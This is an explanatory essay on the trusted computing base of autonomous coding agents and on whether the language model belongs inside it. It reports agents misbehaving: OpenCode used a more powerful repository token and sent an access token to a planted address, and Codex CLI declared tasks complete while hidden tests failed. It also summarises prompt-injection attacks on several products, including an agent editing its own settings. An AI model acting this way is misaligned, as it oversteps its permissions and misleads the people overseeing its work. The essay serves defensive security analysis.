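# The trusted computing base of an autonomous coding agent

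## What is a trusted computing base, and what is a coding agent made of?

A trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components in a computer system that must work correctly for a security policy to hold. A security policy specifies which actions, information flows or results the system's owner forbids. The policy holds even if components outside the TCB misbehave. Security engineers identify the TCB to know which components to inspect closely, since nobody can inspect a whole computer that way.

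A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system that generates text, to do software work. It reads and edits files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. The developer states a goal, and the agent may then take dozens of steps that no one specified in advance. Much of the material it works on comes from strangers. This makes it harder to decide what belongs in the trusted computing base of an agent than in that of an operating system, and people who have tried disagree about whether to include the model.

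Take an ordinary job. A developer has cloned a repository (copied a project's code and its history) from the internet. One of the project's tests fails, and the developer asks an agent to fix it. The same laptop holds cloud credentials, the keys that let whoever has them rent servers or read stored data at the developer's expense. The developer's policy has three clauses:

1. No credentials leave the machine.
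2. Nothing outside the project directory changes.
3. The merged code, meaning the code that the project finally accepts, contains no flaw planted by an outsider.

### The reference monitor

The idea behind the TCB is older than the name. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to let people with different security clearances share a computer, and it asked a panel of specialists how to do so. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's answer. Until then the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. That doesn't stop a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write and run programs, so the panel concluded that whatever controls the execution of those programs had to provide the defence.

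The panel built its proposal on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every request against the policy. A request comes from a subject (a user or a running program) and concerns an object (a file, a device, another program). Anderson pictured the policy as a table with subjects down the side, objects along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it for every request, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in every case.

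A pharmacy counter works roughly this way. Customers can get prescription drugs only through the pharmacist, who hands over what the prescription lists. If customers could alter the prescription or reach the shelves by a side door, they could get drugs they weren't prescribed, however careful the pharmacist was. If the dispensing rules were a thousand pages long, nobody could tell whether the pharmacist had followed them.

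Because the monitor must be invoked every time, Anderson wrote, any programs that skip the check count as part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The Honeywell 635 computer had a register that confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But to read from or write to a device, the program had to call the supervisor of the operating system, GCOS III, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended. Even if GCOS III counted as the monitor, it had to meet the same requirements. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis, and several teams had already broken into it.

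Anderson was more hopeful about systems in which users could only query a database. The machines of the day could support these securely if reliable people built the software and users couldn't write their own programs. If users could write programs, no commercial system was secure enough. A coding agent with command-line access belongs in this harder category because its job is to write and run programs.

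### From the monitor to the trusted computing base

The term "trusted computing base" was in use by 1979. *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a specification written at the MITRE Corporation for the Defense Department, defined the base as the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system and described it as an implementation of a reference monitor. The base must control access to its own code and data as well as to all other code and data. Because it holds all the security mechanisms, proving the base correct is enough to show that the whole system enforces the security policy.

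Nibaldi also sorted policies by whether they concern viewing information or modifying it. In the developer's policy, the credential clause concerns viewing and the directory clause concerns modification. The clause on planted flaws also concerns modification but fits less well, because the developer wants the agent to modify the code and forbids only a certain property of the result. A table of subjects, objects and permissions can't express that restriction.

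Most later writers quote the definition of a trusted computing base (TCB) in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. The National Computer Security Center dated the first edition to 15 August 1983, and the Defense Department adopted it as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. The 1985 edition defines the TCB as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, "including hardware, firmware, and software", which together enforce a security policy (Department of Defense, 1985).

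This definition could be read as covering only the parts built for protection. Gribble (2001), in lecture slides at the University of Washington, used a wider one. Someone who types a password trusts the keyboard's manufacturer, the computer's manufacturer, the operating system, the password library and the application that checks the password. The keyboard wasn't designed as a security mechanism, but a compromised one can leak the password. Gribble's list of what can belong to the base also includes "wetware", meaning people.

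The two readings are closer than they seem, because the Department of Defense also required designers to build the base so that the elements they leave out "need not be trusted to maintain protection". Designers must therefore include the keyboard, whatever its purpose. The wider reading is the useful one for a coding agent, because most of an agent's parts exist to get work done and several of them can still break the policy.

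In the 1985 text, the base can be any size: a small kernel, a filter in front of the system, or the entire system. So every system with a policy has a base, even if its builders never thought about one, and where builders add protection afterwards, the base tends to spread over most of the machine. The Department of Defense also noted that correct enforcement depends both on the mechanisms in the base and on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. Slides that Microsoft (2016) put online list configuration as part of the base and describe it as usually overlooked. A coding agent has plenty of configuration, beginning with the list of commands it may run without asking.

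### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, "trusted" mostly means that the policy depends on a component, whereas in ordinary speech it is a compliment. A component is trustworthy if it deserves that dependence. A family that leaves its spare key with a neighbour trusts the neighbour, whether or not the neighbour is honest. Placing a component in the base therefore doesn't imply that it is trustworthy. Someone should check whether it is, or redesign the system so that nothing depends on it.

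Older texts don't distinguish the words this neatly. The Department of Defense used "trusted computer system" for a machine with enough safeguards to handle secret and unclassified data together, so the term was praise that a manufacturer had to earn through evaluation. In the formal model behind the criteria, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the 1970s, a "trusted subject" is a process that is allowed to break one of the model's rules, for instance to move information that is no longer secret into an unclassified file. Readers who see "trusted model" or "trusted tool" in a product description should check which sense the writer meant.

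### Complete mediation and least privilege

Two design principles recur wherever people try to build a sound trusted computing base. The standard wording of both comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It restates the monitor's always-invoked requirement as advice to designers, and it covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. An office that guards its front door but leaves its loading bay unlocked breaks this rule. So does a guard who recognises a recently dismissed employee and lets them in without checking. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about the second problem in particular. A system that remembers the result of an earlier check to save time must update that result when someone's authority changes.

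Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should work with only the permissions the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder used an airline's booking system to show why people in one organisation need different permissions. Reservation agents can make and cancel bookings for passengers they can name, while boarding agents can also print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline withholds the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Least privilege limits the damage from a mistake. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

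By default, the developer's laptop falls far short of least privilege. A program the developer launches normally runs with all the developer's permissions, so an agent that needs only one project folder and a way to run tests can also read the cloud keys, unless someone has restricted its access.

### One turn of a coding agent

Agents work in a loop, and each pass is called a turn. The harness is the program that runs the loop. It assembles the model's input, carries out the model's requests and returns the results.

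When the developer types "fix the failing test", the harness combines that sentence with standing instructions from the company that makes the agent and descriptions of the tools the model may call. It may also include the file open in the developer's editor and a rule file, which is a text file in the repository, with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells the agent how to behave in this project. In later turns the harness adds retrieved documents, such as documentation pages or bug reports. In the example, the repository came from the internet, so its rule file did too, and the developer may never have read it.

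The harness sends all this to the model, which in most products runs on a company's servers and not on the laptop. Whatever the harness places in the input therefore leaves the machine, so an agent that reads the key file into its input breaks the credential clause, read strictly, even if no one steals the key.

The model returns text, which may include explanations for the developer and requests in a fixed format, such as to read a file, replace specific lines or run a command. The model executes nothing itself. In the example, its first request would probably be to run the test suite and see what fails.

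Several checks can run between the request and its execution. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point in the session, for example before every file edit. The command checker is the code that reads a proposed shell command and decides whether to allow it, refuse it or ask an approver. The approver is usually the developer, but some systems use a second model. The command checker has roughly the same position as the reference monitor of 1972, but that position doesn't by itself make it tamper-proof, complete or small.

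An allowed request goes to the tool runner, which may be part of the harness or a separate program. Many agents also get tools from MCP servers, separate programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. The tool runner may work inside a sandbox, where the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a process can read, write and reach over the network. If the project needs a software package that the laptop lacks, the tool runner fetches it from a package registry, a public store of other people's code.

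In the example, running the tests means running the stranger's code. The test process then opens files and network connections without going through the command checker, which checked only the harmless-looking command that started the tests. Only the operating system and the sandbox, if there is one, can still check what the process does. The model isn't involved either, so a developer who ran the same tests by hand would take the same risk.

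The harness then adds the test output, including any error messages, to the conversation and sends it all back to the model for the next turn. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. The developer or a colleague then reviews the changes and merges them.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that the model treats as an instruction. It works because the harness gives the model the developer's request and the stranger's files as one long sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably shows which words the model should obey. In the example, the outsider's text could be in a code comment, the rule file, a documentation page or the output of a test. The outsider doesn't need an account on the laptop or to be active when the agent reads the text.

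Prompt injection resembles an older attack, the Trojan horse, which the Department of Defense described as a useful program with hidden functions that exploit the legitimate permissions of whoever runs it. Prompt injection similarly exploits the agent's permissions, which are normally the developer's. But a Trojan horse has to be a program, and defenders can try to control which programs run, whereas an injected instruction can be a sentence in a file that the agent has good reason to read.

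### The base changes with the policy

Which components of a system must be trusted depends on the security policy. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* compares security with legality. No system is secure in an absolute sense, just as no action is legal in an absolute sense, since an action that is legal in Britain may be illegal in the United States. Lampson (2005), in *Security in Distributed Systems*, gave the example of a network whose policy is to permit only outgoing web access. The trusted computing base is then the firewall that lets those connections out, and the policy holds even if the office computers behind it have many faults. A policy about who may read the payroll would require trusting a very different set of components.

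The same thing happens between the clauses of a single policy. Suppose that any program on the developer's laptop can read the cloud keys, and that a filter on the office network, running on a separate device, blocks connections to all but a few addresses. The credential clause then depends on the filter, because the cloned code could read the keys and send them anywhere if the filter let it. The directory clause doesn't, because even a misbehaving filter can't override the laptop's file permissions.

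A colleague might also review the finished change on another computer and decide whether to merge it. If the project relies on that review to catch planted flaws, the colleague is inside the base for the planted-flaw clause, because a dishonest colleague can let one through. The colleague is outside the base for the credential clause, because the review happens too late to affect whether the keys leave the laptop.

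Both cases depend on whether the clause could still hold if an adversary fully controlled the component, and the same test applies to any component and any clause. If the clause couldn't hold, the component is in the base for that clause. If it could, some other mechanism must be enforcing it, and anyone who claims this should be able to name that mechanism. This test is stricter than asking whether a component is likely to fail, because it assumes the worst behaviour that the component's position allows. That assumption is right when an outsider may be choosing the text that the agent reads.

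Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) drew a similar boundary in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, between a small amount of hardware and software that security depends on and a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. One of their examples is a message with a digital signature, a code that only the sender's secret key can produce. An adversary who runs the storage that holds the message and the network that carries it can destroy the message but can't forge one, because the recipient checks the signature. The storage and the network are therefore outside the base, and the checking procedure, the encryption and the keys are inside.

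Lampson and colleagues took the hardware and local operating system of each machine as trusted and left them out of the analysis. Most discussions of agents make the same assumption, which is reasonable because an adversary who controls the laptop's operating system can read the keys and write to any folder whatever the agent does. They also noted that components outside the base can still cause trouble. When an untrusted component fails in a well-designed, "fail-secure" system, the system may refuse access that it should have granted, but it won't grant access that it should have refused. An adversary who controls such a component on the developer's laptop might keep the test from ever passing, which would waste the developer's time but wouldn't violate any of the three clauses.

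Asking about one component at a time can mislead when two barriers protect the same clause. Suppose the developer, who already has the network filter, also makes the key file unreadable to the agent and everything it starts. An adversary who defeats only the filter can't read the keys, and one who defeats only the file permission can't send them out. Each barrier on its own seems to be outside the base, but the clause depends on the pair, so the question has to cover them together. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of arrangement, which they called separation of privilege and compared to a safe-deposit box that needs two keys. They said it works because different people or programs hold the two keys. If one administrator's password controls both the laptop's file permissions and the network filter, an adversary who gets that password can defeat both barriers.

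## Which components do published analyses count as trusted, and why do they disagree?

Four papers published between December 2025 and May 2026 set out what belongs in an agent's trusted computing base. They disagree most about the model, which two place inside the base and two place outside. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which policy each paper considers and whether it describes today's agents or recommends a better design.

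### Four lists

In the earliest of the four, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues wrote that in many AI systems the model becomes "a central part of the TCB". This worried them because a model can respond differently to the same input, and nobody can fully explain why it responds as it does. The parts of older TCBs, such as processors and operating system kernels, behave predictably.

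*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) excludes the agent's model, and any other component that uses a language model, from the trusted computing base. In this design, the model proposes an action from a fixed vocabulary, and ordinary code decides whether to carry it out.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and system prompt in the trusted computing base. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine the model's behaviour, and the system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions. Yet the survey also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" and tells operators to validate the model's output before running it.

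Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) argued in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* that builders must treat the model as untrusted and enforce security in the system around it.

| Paper | Inside the base | Where the model stands |
|---|---|---|
| Christodorescu and colleagues, December 2025 | The model, as a central part; no full list | Inside |
| Bhattarai and Vu, February 2026 | The parser that reads proposals, the policy engine, the code that labels data and checks where it may go, the adapters that turn approved proposals into tool calls, the audit log | Outside |
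| Dehghantanha and Homayoun, March 2026 | Model weights and system prompt, the sandboxes and validators around tools, secret storage and the issuing of credentials, the index of private documents | Weights inside, output untrusted |
| Christodorescu and colleagues, May 2026 | The system's core, such as an operating system kernel, and the reference monitor; the policy is separate | Outside |

### Description and prescription

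These lists may disagree because some describe what deployed agents depend on, while others prescribe what agents should depend on. If so, the two kinds of list can differ without contradicting each other.

This explanation fits the two papers by Christodorescu and colleagues well. The same fourteen researchers wrote both. In 2025 they reported what an agent's trusted base had become, and in 2026 they argued for changing it. They kept the older description in an appendix to the later paper, where they discuss an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. They count Copilot's model as part of its base and give this as one reason why the defences they suggest would offer only incomplete guarantees.

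There is also evidence for this description. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks. (Ring 0 is the most privileged level at which a processor runs code.) Only 11 had carried over intact, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. In other cases the function existed, but its protection depended on the model or on a check that another route bypassed.

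Li and colleagues then ran thirteen experiments on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They found that access checks sat in individual tools and didn't cover the whole process, so a write refused by the file tool could still go through the shell. All three agents also accepted a forged entry in a saved session as a real message from the user. If the developer's laptop has no other barrier, the directory clause depends on the model never using the shell to make a forbidden write, which makes the model part of the trusted computing base.

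A sandbox around the whole agent could still enforce that clause. Li and colleagues were studying protection inside the agent, so they disregarded outer sandboxes in their verdicts. Their count therefore shows how little internal protection agents have, but not whether the model is in the trusted computing base on a particular laptop.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list is harder to explain this way, because it includes the weights in the trusted base but classes the model's output as untrusted within a single reference design. The two classifications are compatible if they concern different attacks. One attacker in the survey poisons a model checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, before anyone installs it. An outsider who uses prompt injection gets harmful output without changing the weights. An operator can guard the weights against tampering and also check everything the model writes.

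But if the sandbox on the developer's laptop holds against any output, a poisoned model can't send out the keys or write outside the project, and neither can an injected one. The weights therefore don't need to be in the base for those two clauses. They do for the clause on planted flaws, because a poisoned model could write a flaw into a file it has permission to edit, and the sandbox wouldn't prevent it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun had a similar policy in mind. Their survey lists the integrity of the agent's behaviour among the things to protect, meaning that the agent pursues its intended goals, and a sandbox can't ensure that.

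The choice of policy therefore explains some of the disagreement that the descriptive and prescriptive readings do not. Bhattarai and Vu wanted to guarantee that forbidden actions and forbidden data transfers never happen, a goal they called authorization security. They said that a user with permission to send email can still send a harmful one. In the laptop example, their goal covers the credentials and the directory but not the planted flaw. They can leave the model out of the trusted computing base partly because their policy does not cover harmful uses of permitted actions.

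Published analyses also define the base differently. Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) define it as whatever an attacker can't influence, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun define it as whatever would undermine security if an attacker compromised it. An attacker can influence a model that reads strangers' files, so such a model can't meet the 2025 definition, yet Christodorescu and colleagues include it in the base. Their complaint that agents depend on a component that doesn't deserve trust makes sense if one distinguishes "trusted" from "trustworthy".

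Published analyses disagree in substance about whether language models can be trusted as security checkers. Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) and Bhattarai and Vu reject them, whereas *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, includes two model-based classifiers in its trusted base, although reducing reliance on them is a stated priority. Analyses also differ on whether to count people. *Agent libOS* (2026), another agent operating system design, counts the human who approves a request as trusted, but none of the four lists includes that person.

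Other differences arise only because the lists leave components out. Bhattarai and Vu don't mention the host operating system, but their policy engine has to run on one. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a defence that intercepts an agent's tool calls, warns that leaving the rest of the harness out of the base "does not remove these dependencies". None of the four lists includes the company that runs the model. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor around an untrusted agent, explicitly assumes that the model provider does not collude with the attacker. The developer's credential clause needs the same assumption if the harness ever sends the keys to the provider as part of the model's input.

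### Why the policy itself is trusted

The 2026 paper by Christodorescu and colleagues treats the policy as separate from the trusted computing base, which consults it. The developer's clauses still depend on the policy, because a reference monitor checks only whether a request complies with it. Even a monitor that works perfectly will enforce a faulty policy.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case of this in Claude Code. The product asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but the list of commands that ran without approval mistakenly included one that could do so. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secrets from the developer's machine and use that command to send them out without approval.

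A policy that starts out correct can also be changed. Amp, a coding agent from the company Sourcegraph, was able to edit its own settings file. Injected text could make it add commands to the list that ran automatically, or connect to a server that the attacker controlled. The policy therefore has to be correct, and the agent must be unable to change it. The developer's directory clause doesn't ensure this, because it lets the agent change a settings file inside the project directory. Christodorescu and colleagues recommended that agents be unable to change such files and that a person approve any edit.

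Getting the policy right is harder for an agent than for a phone app. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can declare its permissions once. An agent gets its job in a sentence such as "Fix the failing test", which doesn't list the files it will need to edit or the addresses it will need to contact, and both may change as the work goes on.

Formalizing the policy can also introduce errors. A person can understand "No credentials leave the machine", but a monitor needs a formal definition of "credential". If that definition covers the main key file but omits a backup copy in another folder, the monitor can enforce every line of the policy while the backup leaks.

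Christodorescu and colleagues proposed that a formal policy is correct if it allows and refuses the same requests as the natural-language policy in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because natural language is ambiguous. Someone must first define what a word like "sensitive" refers to on a given machine. The check also requires a reliable way to compare the two policies and a measurable limit on how far they can differ. Christodorescu and colleagues regard all of these as open research problems.

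Existing tools often have a language model translate policies into rules and don't validate the result. This makes the model part of the trusted computing base even if ordinary code does all the enforcing, because an attacker who can influence the translation can influence the rules. A diagram of such a system might show the model outside the security boundary and omit its role in writing the policy.

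Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee has the same dependence. They represent the policy engine as a function that takes an action, its parameters and its context, and returns "allow" or "deny". Their theorem states that if the engine is correct, uses no language model and checks every action, then no output from the model can cause an action that the engine denies. The theorem offers no protection against an action that a badly written policy allows. They acknowledge that humans have to specify the policies and that designing the gate is "genuinely difficult". They recommend strict policies and accept that these will sometimes block legitimate work.

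### Eleven attacks on real products

The main evidence in the 2026 paper is a set of eleven attacks on real agents. Christodorescu and colleagues matched each attack to the security principles it broke, using five principles: least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance, secure information flow and the "human weak link". Secure information flow means that secrets don't reach places where they aren't allowed. The "human weak link" principle means that designers should plan for people who misread a permission prompt or choose the wrong setting.

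The authors marked secure information flow as broken in all eleven cases, so the table below gives only the other principles they marked.

| Target | What the attacker's text led to | Other principles marked |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private data leaked through a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, a coding agent (first case) | The agent's files became public | Least privilege |
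| ChatGPT's memory feature | Later conversations leaked | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | The agent changed its own settings and ran unauthorised code | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek's chat service | An attacker took over an account | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools that use a language model | The terminal carried out unauthorised actions | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent | Personal data leaked from a logged-in site | Human weak link |
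| Devin (second case) | Secrets leaked | Least privilege |
| Cursor, a code editor with an agent | Repository secrets or cloud credentials leaked | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Secrets leaked from the developer's machine | Least privilege |
| A computer-use agent | The agent ran an attacker's commands | Least privilege, human weak link |

According to this table, least privilege failed in six cases, complete mediation in three, and tamper resistance and the human weak link in two each. The written case descriptions differ slightly. They add least privilege to the ChatGPT memory case, add complete mediation and tamper resistance to the Cursor case, and omit the human weak link from the Operator case, which changes the counts to seven, four, three and one, respectively. With so few cases, these differences matter, and the counts are not a sound basis for ranking which principle agents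 need most.

How the authors chose the cases is a bigger limitation. They called the eleven attacks "representative" but gave no selection procedure. When Christodorescu and colleagues presented the same eleven in 2025, they said the attacks were meant to illustrate the variety of vulnerabilities. Ten come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, one of the fourteen authors, and the other comes from the security company Zenity. The write-ups all date from 2024 and 2025. This collection can't show how common any kind of attack is, or how current products would fare.

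It also makes the perfect score for information flow less impressive. Every case begins with an attacker's text steering a model, and the analysis sometimes counts that steering as the violation. In the first Devin case, for example, the stated violation is that the agent accepted instructions from an unknown origin. On that reading, any successful prompt injection breaks secure information flow, so a set made up of prompt injections will score eleven out of eleven.

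The set contains only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often existing defences work. The paper also reports no tests that repeated the attacks after adding the recommended defences to these products. The claim that the principles could have prevented the attacks is an expert judgment, though a plausible one for attacks like the Claude Code leak, where blocking connections to unknown addresses would have closed the route. None of the attacks planted a flaw in merged code, so they provide no evidence about the third clause.

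The cases do show that, in several products people were using, a model that followed a stranger's text could leak secrets or run unauthorised commands because no other component stopped it.

### The case for relying on a robust model

The opposing view is that developers should focus on training the model until it almost never obeys injected text. According to Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), supporters of this view say that system-level security requires expensive redesign, slows agents down and makes them less useful, whereas a better model can go into the existing product.

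The point about usefulness is partly right, because agents often need to follow instructions they find while working. If the cloned repository includes instructions for running its tests, the agent should probably follow them, even though a stranger wrote them. A rule that blocked every outside instruction would block these too, while a good model might distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. In 2025, Christodorescu and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that a model could use its broad knowledge to judge whether a task might cause a security failure.

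In their 2026 reply, they argue that "100% robustness" is hard even to define, because the model would have to judge perfectly what the user meant and whether an instruction could do harm. They also argue that models are too unpredictable to protect something like credentials, since a slight change in the input can produce very different behaviour. Adding a second model as a guard helps less than it seems to, because models with similar training tend to share weaknesses, and text that fools the agent is likely to fool the guard too.

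The argument from ambiguity also applies to their own approach, since whoever writes a formal policy has to work out what the user meant. The advantage of a sandbox is that it can enforce a crude rule, such as blocking every network connection, without anyone having to interpret the user's intentions.

Cryptography and language models both depend on chance, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, but mathematicians can bound an attacker's odds against cryptography under well-studied assumptions. Nobody has a comparable bound for a language model, which is a better reason to distrust one than unpredictability alone. The 2025 paper gives the example of a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better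 by learning from their failures.

Bhattarai and Vu make a different argument, which would apply even to a perfectly well-behaved model. The model receives all its input as one sequence, so a label such as "system message" is just text that an attacker can also write. They conclude that training alone can't guarantee that a model will separate commands from data.

Bhattarai and Vu's theorem shows that the attacker's chance of success is above zero, but that chance could still be very small. They say the result doesn't mean that every deployed agent will fall to an attack, or that training never helps. How much a small chance matters depends on the clause. One successful attack is enough to lose the cloud keys, so the developer has good reason to want a barrier there that doesn't depend on the model.

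The robust-model view is stronger for planted flaws. The policy engine treats an edit that contains a flaw like any other permitted edit, and Bhattarai and Vu don't claim to prevent harm through permitted actions. A model that resists injected text is less likely to make such an edit.

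## Do rule files, retrieved documents and the editor have to be trusted?

Some files in the cloned repository, such as rule files, documentation pages and bug reports, can affect the laptop only through the model. The harness adds their text to the model's input, and nothing happens unless the model then requests an action. The harness or the editor acts on other files directly. For example, a settings file can name a program, which the harness starts without involving the model.

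This difference determines when a file belongs in the trusted computing base. A clause that holds regardless of what the model writes also holds regardless of what it reads. If the developer runs the whole job, including the editor, from an account that can't read the cloud keys, no sentence in a rule file can make the agent leak them. If only the model's good behaviour protects the keys, the credential clause also depends on the rule file, because a hostile sentence might change that behaviour. A model that ignored every hostile sentence would remove this dependence, but nobody can yet show that any model does.

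### Rule files

Developers often put security instructions in rule files, but Claude Code doesn't enforce them. Anthropic's documentation describes the files as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude Code passes the text to the model as a user message. The model tries to follow it, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that it will, and if two instructions conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. Claude Code does enforce the permission rules in its settings, and Anthropic says that nothing in a prompt or rule file changes what they allow.

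*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measures how often a written security rule has a matching control that can enforce it. Yan collected 481 public rule files for Claude Code and extracted 4,661 candidate instructions, of which a language model classed 870 as security rules. The model compared each rule with Claude Code's documented controls, and two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 instructions. Only 4.4% of the security rules had a matching built-in control by the strictest standard, and about 16% did by a looser one.

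A permission rule can enforce a ban on a named command by blocking it. The built-in controls can't enforce "Never commit secrets", because they match commands and file paths and can't search the contents of a commit. The developer's credential clause is difficult to enforce for the same reason, since it applies to a kind of data regardless of which command moves it.

Yan's files came from a search ranked by relevance, and the extraction missed about a third of the security rules, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other projects. They also measure only whether a control exists, not whether anyone had switched it on or written a hook to do the same job. Both kinds of rule look alike on the page, so a developer who writes one can't tell from the text whether anything will enforce it.

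Unenforced rules can still be useful. Yan cites a review in which deleting one sentence about a task's scope raised an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. But in the running example a stranger wrote the rule file, and its sentences could also lead the agent outside its task. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, recommended vetting rule files as carefully as software libraries.

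Rule files in Claude Code can also import other files, and the harness copies their contents into the model's input without a request from the model. A stranger's rule file could import a private file from elsewhere on the laptop, and the harness would send its contents to the company that runs the model. According to Anthropic, Claude Code lists any imports from outside the working directory the first time it finds them in a project, and leaves them out if the developer declines. For the credential clause, imports need their own check because the harness acts on them.

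### A rule file and a gate

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared a rule file with a gate, a filter that blocks listed requests without using a model. The 278-word rule file contained standards for backend code, such as keeping credentials out of source files and logs. Dhuri tested four agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. They worked with no file, with the rule file, or with a neutral file of similar length that contained no checkable rule. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and deposited the analysis code before the first run.

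The main tasks used twenty small web applications that Dhuri had built. Each had a three-step task and five to twelve tests that the agents couldn't read. Claude Code worked through all twenty, and the other agents worked through about twelve.

Dhuri found no benefit from the rule file on these tasks. Automatic checkers flagged 31 possible bugs across all the runs, but all were false alarms, so there were no bugs of those kinds for the file to prevent. The agents also did worse with the file, passing 90.9% of the hidden tests compared with 98.2% without it. Nearly all of that drop came from Codex CLI, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Codex CLI passed every hidden test with the neutral file, so the mere presence of a file didn't cause the drop.

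The cause was one line about idempotency keys, identifiers that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. The rule file required them for any operation that a caller might retry, but it also told agents to implement exactly what each task asked. Codex CLI's code required a key where the task hadn't mentioned one, so the hidden tests, which never sent a key, failed. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex CLI reported the task complete when its own tests passed but fewer than half of the hidden tests did. Dhuri hadn't planned the clash and considers Codex CLI's interpretation defensible, partly because the file recommended the strictest reading of anything ambiguous.

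A well-meant line in a rule file led one agent to change what the code did. The agent mentioned the new requirement in its messages but didn't say that it went beyond the task. Whoever wrote a hostile rule file would have the same influence over the code, which matters for the clause on planted flaws.

Three of the agents, all but Gemini CLI, also met four boundaries:

- A service refused a request, while its documentation described an older route marked "do not use".
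- The agent's credential didn't work, and the repository held a more powerful one along with a description of a destructive administrative route.
- Material that the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send its access token to a particular address.
- A file in the repository recommended an invented software package.

For these runs, Dhuri added a rule about the relevant boundary to the rule file. The gate covered every boundary except the package. Dhuri also switched off the agents' permission prompts, so the results don't show what the prompts would have stopped.

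With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, three without the rule file and two with it. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked every request.

These figures can't show whether a rule file changes what an agent does at a boundary. Dhuri had planned to run the agents with and without the gate in both the no-file and rule-file conditions, but an error in the run script applied the gate to all those runs. So the study never measured how often agents with the rule file would have crossed if nothing had stopped them, which was its main question about boundaries. The difference between three attempts and two, in 45 steps each, is far too small to show whether the rule file had an effect.

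The forbidden kind of request reached the test service in 7 of the 45 neutral-file runs, which had no gate, and the service refused it in 3 of those 7. The rule file may also have had some effect. Without it, OpenCode found a powerful token in the repository and used it in all five of its runs. With a rule against doing so, the token reached the service in none of five runs, although the gate had to block one attempt.

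The gate's perfect record is unsurprising, since it only had to recognise requests that Dhuri had listed in advance for a service Dhuri had built. It does illustrate the benefit of a control outside the model, because the gate's decisions depended only on its fixed list, not on how an agent had read the rule file. A gate for the developer's laptop would be harder to write, because nobody can list every address a stranger's code might send the keys to.

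One intermediate option is to turn the instructions in rule files into checks outside the model, as Dhuri's system *ContextCov* does. Agents complied with 88.3% of the rules under those checks, compared with 67.0% when the rules appeared only in the prompt.

### Retrieved documents, issue threads and memory

An agent fixing a test reads much more than the rule file. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, compared seven AI development tools and found reports of hostile instructions in code comments, documentation, issue titles, pasted logs and responses from other services. Hostile instructions can also arrive in the tool descriptions given to the model. A developer could read the rule file before starting, but can't vet a page the agent chooses to fetch halfway through the job.

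In Dhuri's experiment, agents sent or tried to send a request to the planted address in 6 of 45 runs. In six other runs, the gate removed the instruction before the agent could read it. The agents called the planted instruction suspicious in 27 of the 45 runs, but noticing it didn't always stop them. In one run, OpenCode sent the token, explained in its final message why the instruction was questionable, and added that it had complied because the address was local.

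Issue threads deserve particular suspicion because on many public projects anyone can open one. Dhuri cites *IssueTrojanBench*, a set of malicious requests written as ordinary issues, 66.5% of which got past every guardrail. Nearly all of the refusals came from the models rather than the harnesses around them. If that pattern holds for the developer's agent, the model is usually the only thing protecting the code from a hostile issue.

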